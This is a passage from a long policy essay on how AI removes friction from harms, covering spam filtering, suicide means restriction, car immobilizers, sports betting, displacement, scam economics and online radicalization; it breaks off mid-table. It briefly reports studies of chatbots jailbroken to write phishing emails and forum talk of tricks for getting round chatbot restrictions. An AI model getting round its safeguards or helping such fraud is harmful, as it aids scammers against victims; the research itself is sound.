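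Filtering was the main defense against spam. In the 1990s, administrators began sharing lists of computers that sent spam so that others could refuse mail from them. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularized filters that estimate the probability that a message is spam by comparing its words with those in the user's past spam and legitimate mail. His own filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000. Large email providers later combined such methods with checks on whether a message came from the domain it claimed. When enough users marked a message as spam, a provider could block it for everyone else. Proposals to make senders' computers do a small amount of work for each message never became a general requirement.

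Spam also earned very little per message. In 2008 Chris Kanich and other computer scientists in California infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and changed the links in its spam to point to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million messages produced 28 attempted purchases. With so few buyers, a better filter could make a campaign unprofitable.

Several features of email made this possible. Sorting a message took a computer about as little work as sending one, so filtering capacity grew with volume and people's attention was never the main defense. Mistakes in either direction did little harm, since deleting a missed advertisement takes a second and a user can usually rescue a good message from the spam folder. Spam was also repetitive, which made it cheap to send but easy to recognize.

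AI weakens that last advantage. Filters worked partly because writing a different message for each recipient was tedious, and a language model removes that tedium. Filters can still check the sender's record and the links in a message, which new wording doesn't change, and they can use language models too. But the history of spam is weaker evidence about carefully personalized fraud than about bulk advertising. Filtering has also had a drawback for legitimate senders, since people who run their own small mail servers often struggle to get messages past the large providers' filters.

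### A test

The comparison suggests a test for when a harm changes in kind. The test starts with whatever contains the harm now, such as a responder's time, the effort of choosing a target, the rarity of fakes or an insurer's reserves. The harm changes in kind if its new volume or timing would defeat that protection, and neither the protection nor a substitute can grow quickly enough at a cost defenders can bear. Otherwise, there is only more of the same harm. Measuring volume and timing from a fixed date keeps a series of small steps from escaping notice.

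| Case | What contained the harm | Can it, or a substitute, keep up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email | Users' attention, then filters | Yes, for most spam | More of the same |
| Police tracking | The cost of agents | Not by itself; courts can require warrants | Change in kind |
| Fake voices | The difficulty of imitation | Often, if the listener can call back | Depends on the setting |
| AI-written lawsuits | The price of a lawyer, then judges' time | Only slowly | Change in kind if filings near capacity |
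| A flaw in shared software | Losses at different times | Only with large outside reserves | Change in kind if losses exceed them |

An increase in a harm can still be worse than a change in its kind. Ten times as many burglaries would be a disaster even if the police kept up with every case. But the two need different remedies. More investigators can deal with more of the same harm, but they can't make it safe to trust a familiar voice again.

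The hardest part is estimating where the limit is before reaching it. Overload usually gives some warning because waiting times lengthen well before arrivals equal capacity, which makes them a better indicator than the number of cases. Joint losses may give no warning, because the years before the first large one look the same as years when there was no danger.

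## What happened when obstacles were raised or removed in the past

Invented pass rates can show how a chain of obstacles works, but not how strongly people respond to a real obstacle. Researchers can measure that response when an obstacle appears or disappears at a known time, for reasons that have little to do with the people it affects. They call such an event a natural experiment.

### Household gas in Britain

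Until the 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating was poisonous. Over the next decade or so, the gas industry switched to cheaper, non-toxic supplies. This put an obstacle in the way of suicide, but the industry's motive was commercial, so the obstacle was a natural friction.

Annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, according to Clarke and Mayhew's *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988). In most other European countries, suicides were still increasing. Gas caused 40% of the 1963 deaths, about 2,290, and almost none by 1975. Since total suicides fell by 2,021, deaths by other methods must have risen by only about 265, or 12% of the 1963 gas deaths.

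There is good reason to think that suicides fell because the gas supply became less toxic. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story* that gas suicides fell in both sexes and every age group as the supply became less toxic. Economic recovery can't explain the drop, because unemployment was rising. Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by other methods closely tracked unemployment between 1955 and 1980, so total suicides might well have increased if the gas had stayed toxic.

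Some people did turn to other methods. This is displacement, a shift of blocked harm to another method, target, place or time. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that displacement partly offset the fall among women and younger men, but hardly at all among older men. The paper concluded that the benefit depends on how popular the lost method was and whether people have an alternative they find acceptable. Estimates of displacement also depend on the years chosen. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) calculated that the rate of suicide by other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales, far more than the 1963 and 1975 totals imply.

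The main reason for doubt is the Netherlands, where gas suicides almost disappeared between 1962 and 1973, yet the overall suicide rate rose by 31%. In a follow-up, *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew argued that a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit there, but they couldn't rule out displacement to other methods. Rates collected by Lim and colleagues suggest that a general rise did occur. Dutch gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by 34.2 per million, so even complete displacement would explain only 40% of that increase. Gas had also accounted for just 21% of Dutch suicides, so its loss affected the total less than in England and Wales.

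Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisonous products in 26 countries. For 29 restrictions, they could compare the change in deaths from the restricted product with the change in deaths by other methods. If people had always switched methods, there would have been one extra death by another method for each death prevented. They estimated 0.06 extra deaths, with a margin of error from a small decrease to an increase of 0.25. The comparison doesn't adjust for trends already under way, but it makes complete switching look very unlikely.

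The criminologists Clarke and Mayhew concluded that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should prevent many crimes too. The gas case became a central argument for a research tradition called situational crime prevention. Its practitioners try to reduce one specific kind of crime by changing the setting in which it happens, so that the crime is harder, riskier or less rewarding. They don't try to change the offender's character. Most of what researchers know about deliberate friction comes from this tradition.

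### Car immobilizers

An immobilizer is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without the right key, which prevents hot-wiring. The European Union required one in every new car sold from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compared Dutch theft rates for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers fitted the device to different models in different years, so the economists could separate its effect from the effects of a car's age and national theft trends.

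The device reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. The risk for older cars without it rose by about 26%, though that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the second figure from the first to estimate a net reduction of 46%, at a cost of about €1,500 per theft prevented.

The subtraction is only a rough guide, because the total depends on how many cars have the device. If both percentages are right and every car was equally at risk beforehand, fitting the device to half the cars on the road would reduce thefts by 23%, and fitting it to nine in ten would reduce them by 62%. Displacement therefore mattered most in the early years and faded as owners scrapped their old cars. Thieves don't seem to have moved to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft was falling too, but the study didn't cover other crimes.

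Thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the device. The method required preparation and technical knowledge, so it was more useful to professionals than to joyriders. Joyriders could still take old cars, which were no use to professionals who needed recent models to sell.

### Sports betting in the United States

Evidence about removing an obstacle is scarcer. One of the best cases began in May 2018, when the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. Since then, 39 states and the District of Columbia have legalized it, and most of them allow betting on a phone. A bet that used to require a trip to a casino or an illegal bookmaker now takes a few taps. Mowshowitz uses sports betting as his main example of an activity that was tolerable while it was annoying to do. He would require bets to be placed in person rather than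 ban them.

Goss and Mangrum's *Sports Betting Across Borders* (2026) compares counties where online betting became legal with counties at least 60 miles from any state that allowed it. Spending at online sportsbooks rose about tenfold, and about 3% of the population took up betting. The share of people with a debt at least 90 days overdue rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. Their summary on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), calculates that this implies a rise of 10 points among the new bettors, to roughly double the usual rate. The calculation assumes that the whole increase occurred among those 3%. If existing bettors also bet more and fell behind, the true figure for new bettors is lower.

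State borders provide a second test. Bettors must be in a state that allows betting when they place a bet, but they don't have to live there. In counties less than 15 miles from such a state, spending rose only about 14% as much as it did across the border, and 60 miles away it hardly rose at all. Television advertising probably reached people on both sides, so a short drive seems to have been enough to deter most would-be bettors.

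*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) studied the bank and card transactions of 230,000 households. The money for legal betting came out of savings rather than other gambling or ordinary spending, and each dollar bet reduced net investment by about a dollar. Households already short of money ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

Legalization made betting more convenient, but it also brought advertising and the reassurance of dealing with a lawful company. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* comes closer to isolating the effect of convenience, because it covers states that already had legal in-person betting and then added online betting. Using credit reports for about 7 million people, it finds that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after any kind of legalization, and by about 12 points when those states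 added online betting.

The 12-point figure is hard to accept. If only 3% of people took up betting and nobody else's score changed, each new bettor would have lost an average of 400 points on a 300-to-850 scale. Either betting damaged the finances of many more people than that, or the states that added online betting differed in some other way. The tenfold rise in spending may also overstate the growth in betting, because it counts only deposits at online sportsbooks. A bet once placed in cash with an illegal bookmaker would show up as new. Still, all three studies find that household finances got worse.

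### Where blocked crime goes

In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention to test the common objection that offenders blocked from one kind of crime will simply move to another. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators saw signs of this displacement in 26% of 572 tests, and signs of the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in 27%. In diffusion, crime also falls where the measure doesn't apply, for instance because burglars who don't know which houses have new locks avoid the whole neighborhood.

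| Possible shift | Number of tests | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't mean that a quarter of blocked crime moves elsewhere. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of size, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs.

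Another problem is that nearly half the tests checked whether crime had moved to another place, while only 9% checked whether offenders had changed their method. A researcher who counts burglaries on the next street won't notice a burglar who has switched to internet fraud.

Card fraudsters changed methods in this way after British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. The chip produces a new code for each purchase, so thieves can't copy it as they had copied magnetic stripes, but it gives no protection when a customer types a card number into a website. According to payments industry figures, losses from remote purchases rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Losses from counterfeit cards also rose over that period, from about £130 million to £170 million, because criminals could still use copied stripes in countries whose shops had no chip readers.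 As those countries adopted chips, counterfeit losses fell to about £48 million in 2010. Total card fraud rose from £505 million in 2004 to £610 million in 2008, then fell to £365 million in 2010.

The same shift followed in the United States, where shops that couldn't read chips became liable for some counterfeit fraud in October 2015. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of that rise would have happened even without chips, because online shopping was growing.

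Controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, had an even shorter effect. In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in *The War on Drugs* (2009) that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly did so within 18 months, as producers found other supplies. The shutdown still prevented a good deal of harm while the shortage lasted.

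In the following decade, many states restricted sales of cold medicines that contained a methamphetamine precursor. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found in 2014 that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% but detected no change in consumption of the drug. Small producers who depended on pharmacies seem to have given up, while larger traffickers kept the market supplied.

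### What makes an effect last

| Obstacle added | How planned the act is | Close substitute | Who does it | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic gas | Often impulsive | Few that people found acceptable | Individuals | At least a decade in England and Wales |
| Immobilizers | Both kinds | Older cars, until owners scrapped them | Joyriders and professionals | About ten years before thieves found a way round |
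| Chip cards | Planned | Remote purchases; at first, shops abroad | Often organized groups | Lasting for counterfeits, but remote fraud grew |
| Precursor controls | Planned | Other suppliers | Organized producers | Four to 18 months |

The pattern fits the main predictors of displacement listed by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other targets and methods, and whether other opportunities are close by. Someone who steals because it is easy will usually stop when it becomes hard, whereas a career criminal is more likely to spend time learning something new. Organized trades also have customers, so when a shortage drives up the price of a drug, whoever finds another source earns more.

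Four cases can't show which of these factors matters most, because planning, organization and close substitutes tend to occur together. Some evidence suggests that substitutes are decisive. Check fraud takes planning and is done for money, but new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced it, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had moved to other crimes. Even professional car thieves had trouble for years once every recent model had an immobilizer. Conversely, many suicidal acts are impulsive, yet some people in Britain did turn to other methods.

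### From physical obstacles to cognitive ones

Most of these obstacles were physical, or required travel or a particular product, whereas AI mainly removes cognitive ones. The lesson about impulsive acts probably carries over, because a delay gives someone time to reconsider, whether the delay comes from a long drive or a difficult form. A bank may delay an unusual payment for the same reason.

The reassuring evidence on displacement applies less well once offenders can use AI. Blocked offenders often give up partly because they know only a few ways to commit crime, and learning another takes time. If an AI system reduces this cognitive friction by explaining an unfamiliar fraud, or by carrying out the parts an offender doesn't understand, more of the people who would once have stopped may switch to another crime. Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations from before offenders had such help,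 so their 26% figure for displacement may be too low for crimes committed with a computer.

Physical and cognitive obstacles also fail at different speeds. A thief has to get past each car's lock separately, but once somebody works out how to defeat a kind of lock, others can use the same instructions. Thieves had to get past each car's immobilizer separately too, but once they understood the electronics, the protection weakened across many cars. An AI model that supplies a missing skill can remove the obstacle for all its users the day it is released, whereas Dutch drivers took more than a decade to replace most of the cars without immobilizers.

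## Financial crime: cheap persuasion, scarce ways to cash out

To profit from a scam, criminals have to persuade someone to hand over money and then convert it into something they can spend. Persuasion is mostly reading, writing and talking, which AI has made cheap. Collecting the proceeds still takes bank accounts, cash and people who will lend their names. How much AI adds to a particular kind of fraud therefore depends on which step was limiting it.

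### The steps of a scam

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of scam, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A typical scam begins with a text message or a new contact on a dating app. The scammer moves the conversation to a private messaging app, builds trust, and steers the victim to a fake trading platform that shows fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees, takes those too, and disappears.

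Most scams follow a similar harm script, the ordered list of steps that a person must complete to bring about a harm:

| Step | The old friction | What AI changes | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | Sifting through strangers takes hours | Reads profiles and writes to each person individually | Platforms limit new accounts and bulk messages |
| Winning trust | Weeks of fluent conversation; a believable voice, face or document | Does much of the talking; imitates voices and faces; forges documents | Some people are wary, or ask a friend |
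| Obtaining payment | The victim hesitates, or the bank asks questions | Answers doubts at once, at any hour | Bank checks and payment delays |
| Cashing out | The gang needs an account that doesn't lead back to it | Helps to recruit account holders and to fool identity checks | Usable accounts are scarce; banks and exchanges freeze funds |
| Laundering | Hiding the trail takes more accounts, companies and partners | Plans transfers and writes the paperwork | Partners may steal or inform; records survive |

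Conversing with scam victims used to take so much labor that gangs resorted to slavery. The FBI reports that organized criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labor. A language model can write the same messages in many languages and vary them across thousands of conversations, so that neither victims nor filters recognize a script.

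Other steps have barely changed. In what the FBI calls gold courier scams, somebody has to collect cash or precious metals from the victim in person. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about these scams in 2025, but losses came to $311.8 million, about $430,000 per complaint. Gangs have to pay the courier, who may be arrested, and this is probably one reason they use the method on people with a lot of money.

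### The profit threshold

An approach to a possible victim is worth making if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the victim pays, *L* is the amount the criminal receives and *c* is the cost of the approach. With a 1% chance of success, a $50 approach needs a victim who can lose more than $5,000. If the approach costs $0.50, a $50 victim is enough.

Many more people can lose $50 than $5,000. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, the median loss per scam was $500. If 1% of approaches succeed, a $500 scam is profitable only if each approach costs less than $5. Five dollars buys a few minutes of a person's time, but a great deal of AI-written conversation. Cheap conversation therefore removes much of the protection that, according to Herley, kept most internet users safe.

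The simple threshold leaves out the cost of cashing out. If collecting each payment costs a fixed amount *m*, the condition becomes

*p* × (*L* − *m*) > *c*

Suppose *m* is $200. The $50 approach is now profitable only if the victim can lose more than $5,200, and the $0.50 approach only if the victim can lose more than $250. Even if AI made the approach free, the threshold would fall only to $200, the cost of cashing out. Once persuasion is cheap, most of the protection for people with small savings comes from whatever makes stolen money hard to collect.

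### Why scammers told absurd stories

Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) explains why scammers use a story most people have already heard, in which a Nigerian official needs help moving a fortune. Sending the email to a million people costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation that a person has to conduct. If the respondent becomes suspicious two weeks later, the scammer has wasted that time. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the people who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

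An invented example shows how this works, and how it changes when conversation becomes cheap. Each victim who pays loses $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who eventually pay | 20 | 10 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $50 | −$10,000 | $17,500 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $0.50 | $39,500 | $19,975 |

When a conversation costs $50, the scammer needs at least one in 40 of the people who reply to pay just to break even. The plausible email loses money because only one in 50 pay, while one in five pay after replying to the absurd one. When a conversation costs $0.50, one in 4,000 is enough. The plausible email then earns about twice as much as the absurd one and takes money from twice as many people.

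On this reasoning, AI should make the openings of scams more believable, because scammers have less need to screen out skeptics. Advice to watch for clumsy stories and bad spelling would then protect fewer people, and deliberately wasting scammers' time would achieve less. These are predictions from a model, and they depend on AI being able to sustain the conversation as well as start it.

### Experiments with automated persuasion

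Experiments so far suggest that AI can tailor phishing emails as well as human experts can, at least with volunteers. In late 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link, to 101 people for their study *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient got 54%, and so did emails that an AI system had researched and written. Because the AI didn't need the experts' time, tailored emails become profitable to send to far more people.

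In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen reported that 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in phishing emails written by commercial chatbots. That is much lower than the 54% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different people and different emails, so the gap is weak evidence about whether older people are harder to fool. Both studies measured clicks, which happen before a victim loses any money.

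Romance scams are a harder test because trust has to last. Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam industry insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) and concluded that 87% of the labor consisted of routine conversation that AI could take over. They also ran a week-long experiment in which participants exchanged messages with human operators and an AI agent, without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and at the end 46% complied with a harmless request from it, compared with 18% for the human operators.

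The experiment had only 22 participants, and agreeing to something harmless is much easier than sending savings to a stranger. It is still good evidence that AI can do the work that gangs have been trafficking people to do. It doesn't show that the gangs would earn more, because nobody in the experiment had to move any money.

### Why a stolen password isn't money

Dinei Florêncio and Herley, both researchers at Microsoft, examined that last problem in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012). A thief who has the password to a bank account can order a transfer, but the transfer leaves a record and the bank can usually reverse it. If the thief sent the money to his own account, he would identify himself and probably lose the money. He therefore needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money in their own account, withdraws it and forwards it in a way that nobody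 can reverse. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule owes the difference. American banks generally refund customers for unauthorized transfers, so the mule often bears the loss.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that the supply of mules, not stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Suppose a gang has passwords to accounts containing $1 million, and ten mules who can each pass on $9,000 before a bank notices. The gang can steal only $90,000, even if AI helps it steal twice as many passwords.

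A case in the FBI's report shows how scarce usable accounts can be. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying property received an email that appeared to come from the title company, and wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The bank froze the money. The account belonged to another victim, whom scammers had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, criminals tricked a city government office in Oregon into wiring more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and raised the alarm, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

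In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze money in 3,900 such cases and saved 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. That rate doesn't apply to fraud in general, because the $1.16 billion was less than 6% of all losses reported to the bureau that year, and a freeze works only if the victim reports the theft before the money has moved on. Gangs with plenty of mules can also counter freezes by splitting up the money. The FBI describes account takeovers that send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks.

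Florêncio and Herley's argument is strongest when a thief moves money without the owner's consent, which is the case they had in mind. Scammers can avoid part of the difficulty of cashing out by persuading the owner to send the money. Victims sent the money themselves in 49% of the scams in Gallup's survey, and banks have often had less duty to refund payments that customers made themselves. Victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of all the scams in the survey.

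Scammers avoid more of the problem with cryptocurrency, because they can receive it without a mule's bank account and no bank can reverse the payment. It was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, or 54% of the total. Criminals who want ordinary money must still sell the cryptocurrency, and large exchanges check their customers' identities and can freeze accounts. But these controls apply after the victim's money has gone, so they help the victim less than a reversible bank transfer would.

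AI may also make mules easier to find. The account owner in the Missouri case had been deceived, and a scammer who can talk people out of their savings can use the same skills to talk them into forwarding a payment. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says scammers use AI to make identification documents, and forged documents could help them open accounts without a mule. The supply of accounts is therefore not fixed, but scammers lose accounts when banks catch and close them, whereas they can resend a good phishing email for free.

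### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI published its first figures on AI-related crime in April 2026. Of the 1,008,597 complaints it received in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million. AI figured in about 7% of losses to investment scams, but in only 2% of losses to romance scams and 1% to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

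About three-quarters of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency. This is consistent with easier persuasion doing the most damage where payments are hardest to reverse, but it is weak evidence, because victims of investment scams usually pay in cryptocurrency whether or not the scam involves AI.

Gallup's survey gives a much higher share. People who knew of a scam in their household in 2025 said 12% of these scams involved AI or a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording). The survey also implies far larger losses, about $68 billion for adults who were scammed themselves. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average.

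| | FBI | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | People and organizations that filed a complaint | A representative sample of adults |
| What is counted | Internet crime of all kinds, including data breaches and harassment | Deception that cost someone money, online or not |
| Total losses in 2025 | $20.877 billion | About $68 billion |
| Share involving AI | 2.2% of complaints, 4.3% of losses | 12% of scams |
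| How AI gets recorded | It comes up in the complaint | The survey asks about it directly |

Much of the difference in losses comes from scams that nobody reported to the authorities. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 13% of scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. They reported 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more, but only 3% of those that cost less than $125. The FBI's figures therefore leave out many of the small scams that a lower profit threshold should encourage. The difference in AI's share probably comes partly from the questions, since people are more likely to mention AI when asked about it. Multiplying Gallup's 12% by its $68 billion would not give the losses to AI scams, because scams with AI may cost victims more or less than others.

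beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a third estimate, from a Consumer Federation of America report that puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is 7.1 times the FBI's figure for AI, and the report's estimate for all online crime is also 7.1 times the FBI's total. The $6.3 billion therefore appears to be the FBI's figure scaled up on the assumption that victims report AI scams as often as other scams, so it adds less than a separate measurement would.

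All these figures depend on victims noticing the AI, and the FBI warns that many don't. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed, let alone how the scammer was writing the messages. But a scam that used AI might have succeeded without it, so even a complete count wouldn't measure uplift, the increase in criminals' success or the fall in their costs due to AI.

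The trend in total losses doesn't show whether AI has transformed fraud either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, after rising by 33% in 2024 and 21% in 2023, so there is no obvious break in the totals yet.

### What criminals say to one another

Evidence from criminals themselves comes mainly from open forums where they trade tools and advice. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages, covering over 15 years, for terms related to AI. They found 97,895 relevant threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They analyzed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

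The researchers compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy an automated system that does the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants bring in more beginners and save experts some time, but the business stays much as it was. Up to the end of 2025, the forums showed only traces of either. Experienced programmers used chatbots for routine code, much as they had used search engines before. Beginners got little out of them because they couldn't tell what was wrong when the code failed.

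Beginners also had little need for AI-written code. Since the 2000s, they have been able to rent services or copy ready-made scripts and commit many crimes without programming, so a lack of coding skill was rarely what held them back. Hughes and colleagues found that organization mattered more, including the dull work of administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. They found no market on the forums for AI tools that automate cashing out.

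The clearest gains were in schemes that criminals had already automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts, junk websites that earn advertising money, and some romance scams. Even there, the gains tended to shrink as automated messages spread. Forum members complained that people had grown suspicious of these messages, and that some likely victims of romance scams now preferred to talk to chatbots knowingly. One member advised another, who was working with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and charge more. If this is typical, sending more low-cost messages lowers the value of each one, and the chance *p* in the profit threshold falls along with the cost *c*.

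The forums also offer some evidence that AI companies' safeguards work as deliberate friction. After late 2024, members reported that tricks for getting round a chatbot's restrictions often stopped working within a week. Determined users found new ones, but it is hard to build a large operation on a method that may fail within days.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, but not the closed groups or scam compounds behind many of the largest losses. Hughes and colleagues say that their data offer little direct insight into the use of deepfakes against companies, which seems to be the work of more professional criminals. People with a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful technique would normally lead someone to sell tools or guides, and they would expect to have seen the advertisements. That argument is persuasive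 for hobbyists, but less so for a gang with its own programmers and no wish to help competitors.

### Have later models changed the picture?

The original study ended just before AI coding tools improved sharply, so Hughes and colleagues extended it to July 10, 2026. They found that forum members had taken up Anthropic's Claude for programming in large numbers from January, as legitimate programmers had. Adoption was no longer patchy, but most of the original conclusions held. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and members often announced finished software and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. AI agents mostly did routine administration and ran fake accounts.

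The conclusion about skill is the most likely to go out of date. Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals do, because a technique also has to be cheaper and more reliable than the old one. But beginners struggled because they couldn't correct the AI's mistakes, and they don't need that expertise if the model makes few mistakes. Mythos Preview's success in the simulated corporate attack described earlier suggests that this obstacle is shrinking. More capable models have come out since July.

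Better models do less to weaken the finding that most of these criminals were not held back by a lack of skill. Like the extra passwords in Florêncio and Herley's argument, a program that breaks into accounts more easily adds little income if the thief can't collect the money. It could still do great harm in crimes that need no mule, such as stealing cryptocurrency directly or demanding it as ransom.

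If AI is making it easier to cash out, we should see other signs, such as a trade in automated laundering services or a fall in what mules charge. Legitimate versions of some of the tools already exist. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI agents use other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, grew from 27% to 65% of use. The fast-growing tools included high-stakes ones for financial transactions. One of these lets an agent send cryptocurrency, which could save a launderer hours of clerical work, but the agent would still need an account that no exchange had frozen.

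## Online radicalization: recruiters, doubts and friends who notice

Political violence, like fraud, often begins with persuasion, which AI has made easy. But most people who come to hold extreme beliefs never attack anyone, so easier persuasion adds much violence only if the remaining obstacles are weak. Researchers distinguish ideological radicalization, in which someone's beliefs become more extreme, from tactical radicalization, in which a person or group turns to more violent methods, and either can happen without the other.

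### Why so few believers act

In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman asked why there were so few Muslim terrorists when groups such as al-Qaeda were trying to recruit from more than a billion people. He estimated that fewer than one Muslim in 100,000 had joined these groups since the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the book's description, as quoted by the United Nations Alliance of Civilizations, Islamist terrorists had killed at most three dozen of the 140,000 people murdered in the United States since those attacks. Deseret News later put the total at 123 of more than 240,000, or about one in 2,000. A 2016 attack on a Florida nightclub killed 49 of the 123.

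Kurzman explains this partly by extremists' unpopularity and partly by their incompetence. According to Cimino's (2011) review of the book, Kurzman says they often miss their targets, attract few followers and quarrel among themselves. The book opens with Mohammad Taheri-Azar, who in 2006 drove a rented car into a crowded plaza at Kurzman's own university, hoping to kill as many students as possible. He injured nine people and killed nobody. He had written beforehand that he wanted to use a handgun but couldn't get a permit.

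A London court's sentencing remarks, *R v Muhammad Billal* (2026), describe a teenager in Lancashire with few or no close friends. In 2023 he came across Islamic State songs on TikTok, whose algorithm then showed him more. He easily found and joined an online group of about 25 extremists, who gave him access to thousands of documents, and he read them for about five hours a day. He stopped going to his mosque because the imam wasn't extreme enough, and had soon cut himself off from the people most likely to argue with him.

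The practical steps gave him more trouble. He planned to shoot members of the public, and paid £660 in Bitcoin to an online gun dealer without being sure the gun was real. He canceled the order after a contact suggested that he join Islamic State in Somalia instead. A recruiter then questioned him about his age, experience and beliefs, whether he had ever been arrested, whether he had relatives in the police or armed forces, and who knew of his plans. Satisfied, the recruiter guided him through the paperwork and paid for his visa. Officers stopped him at Manchester Airport in November 2024. He immediately tried to book another flight, but had no bank card.

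No chatbot appears in the court's account of these events. A chatbot could have done much of what the recruiter did, since most of it was conversation and form-filling, but it couldn't have supplied a real gun or persuaded fighters in Somalia to trust a stranger.

| Friction | How it stops believers from acting | What a chatbot changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a group | Extremists are few and cautious | Little, since social media already does this |
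| Recruiters' time | Each prospect takes hours of conversation | Can do most of the talking, in many languages |
| Vetting | Groups reject people who may be informers | Can ask the questions, but can't vouch for anyone |
| Disagreement | Friends, relatives or clergy argue back | Provides company that may not argue |
| Moral limits | Killing strangers seems wrong | May reassure the person, or may object |
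| Incompetence | Plans are poor and equipment fails | Explains and plans; leaves the physical work |
| Exposure | Someone hears of the plan and reports it | Gives the person somewhere else to confide |

### Brakes inside extremist groups

Extremists also restrain one another. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018), in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, note that most groups commit less violence than they could. They studied three very different movements: jihadists in Britain and abroad, the British extreme right of the 1990s, and British animal liberation activists from the 1970s to the early 2000s. They looked for occasions when members warned against escalation, tried to stop it or punished it afterwards, and sorted these practices into five types with 20 subtypes.

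| Type of brake | What members ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
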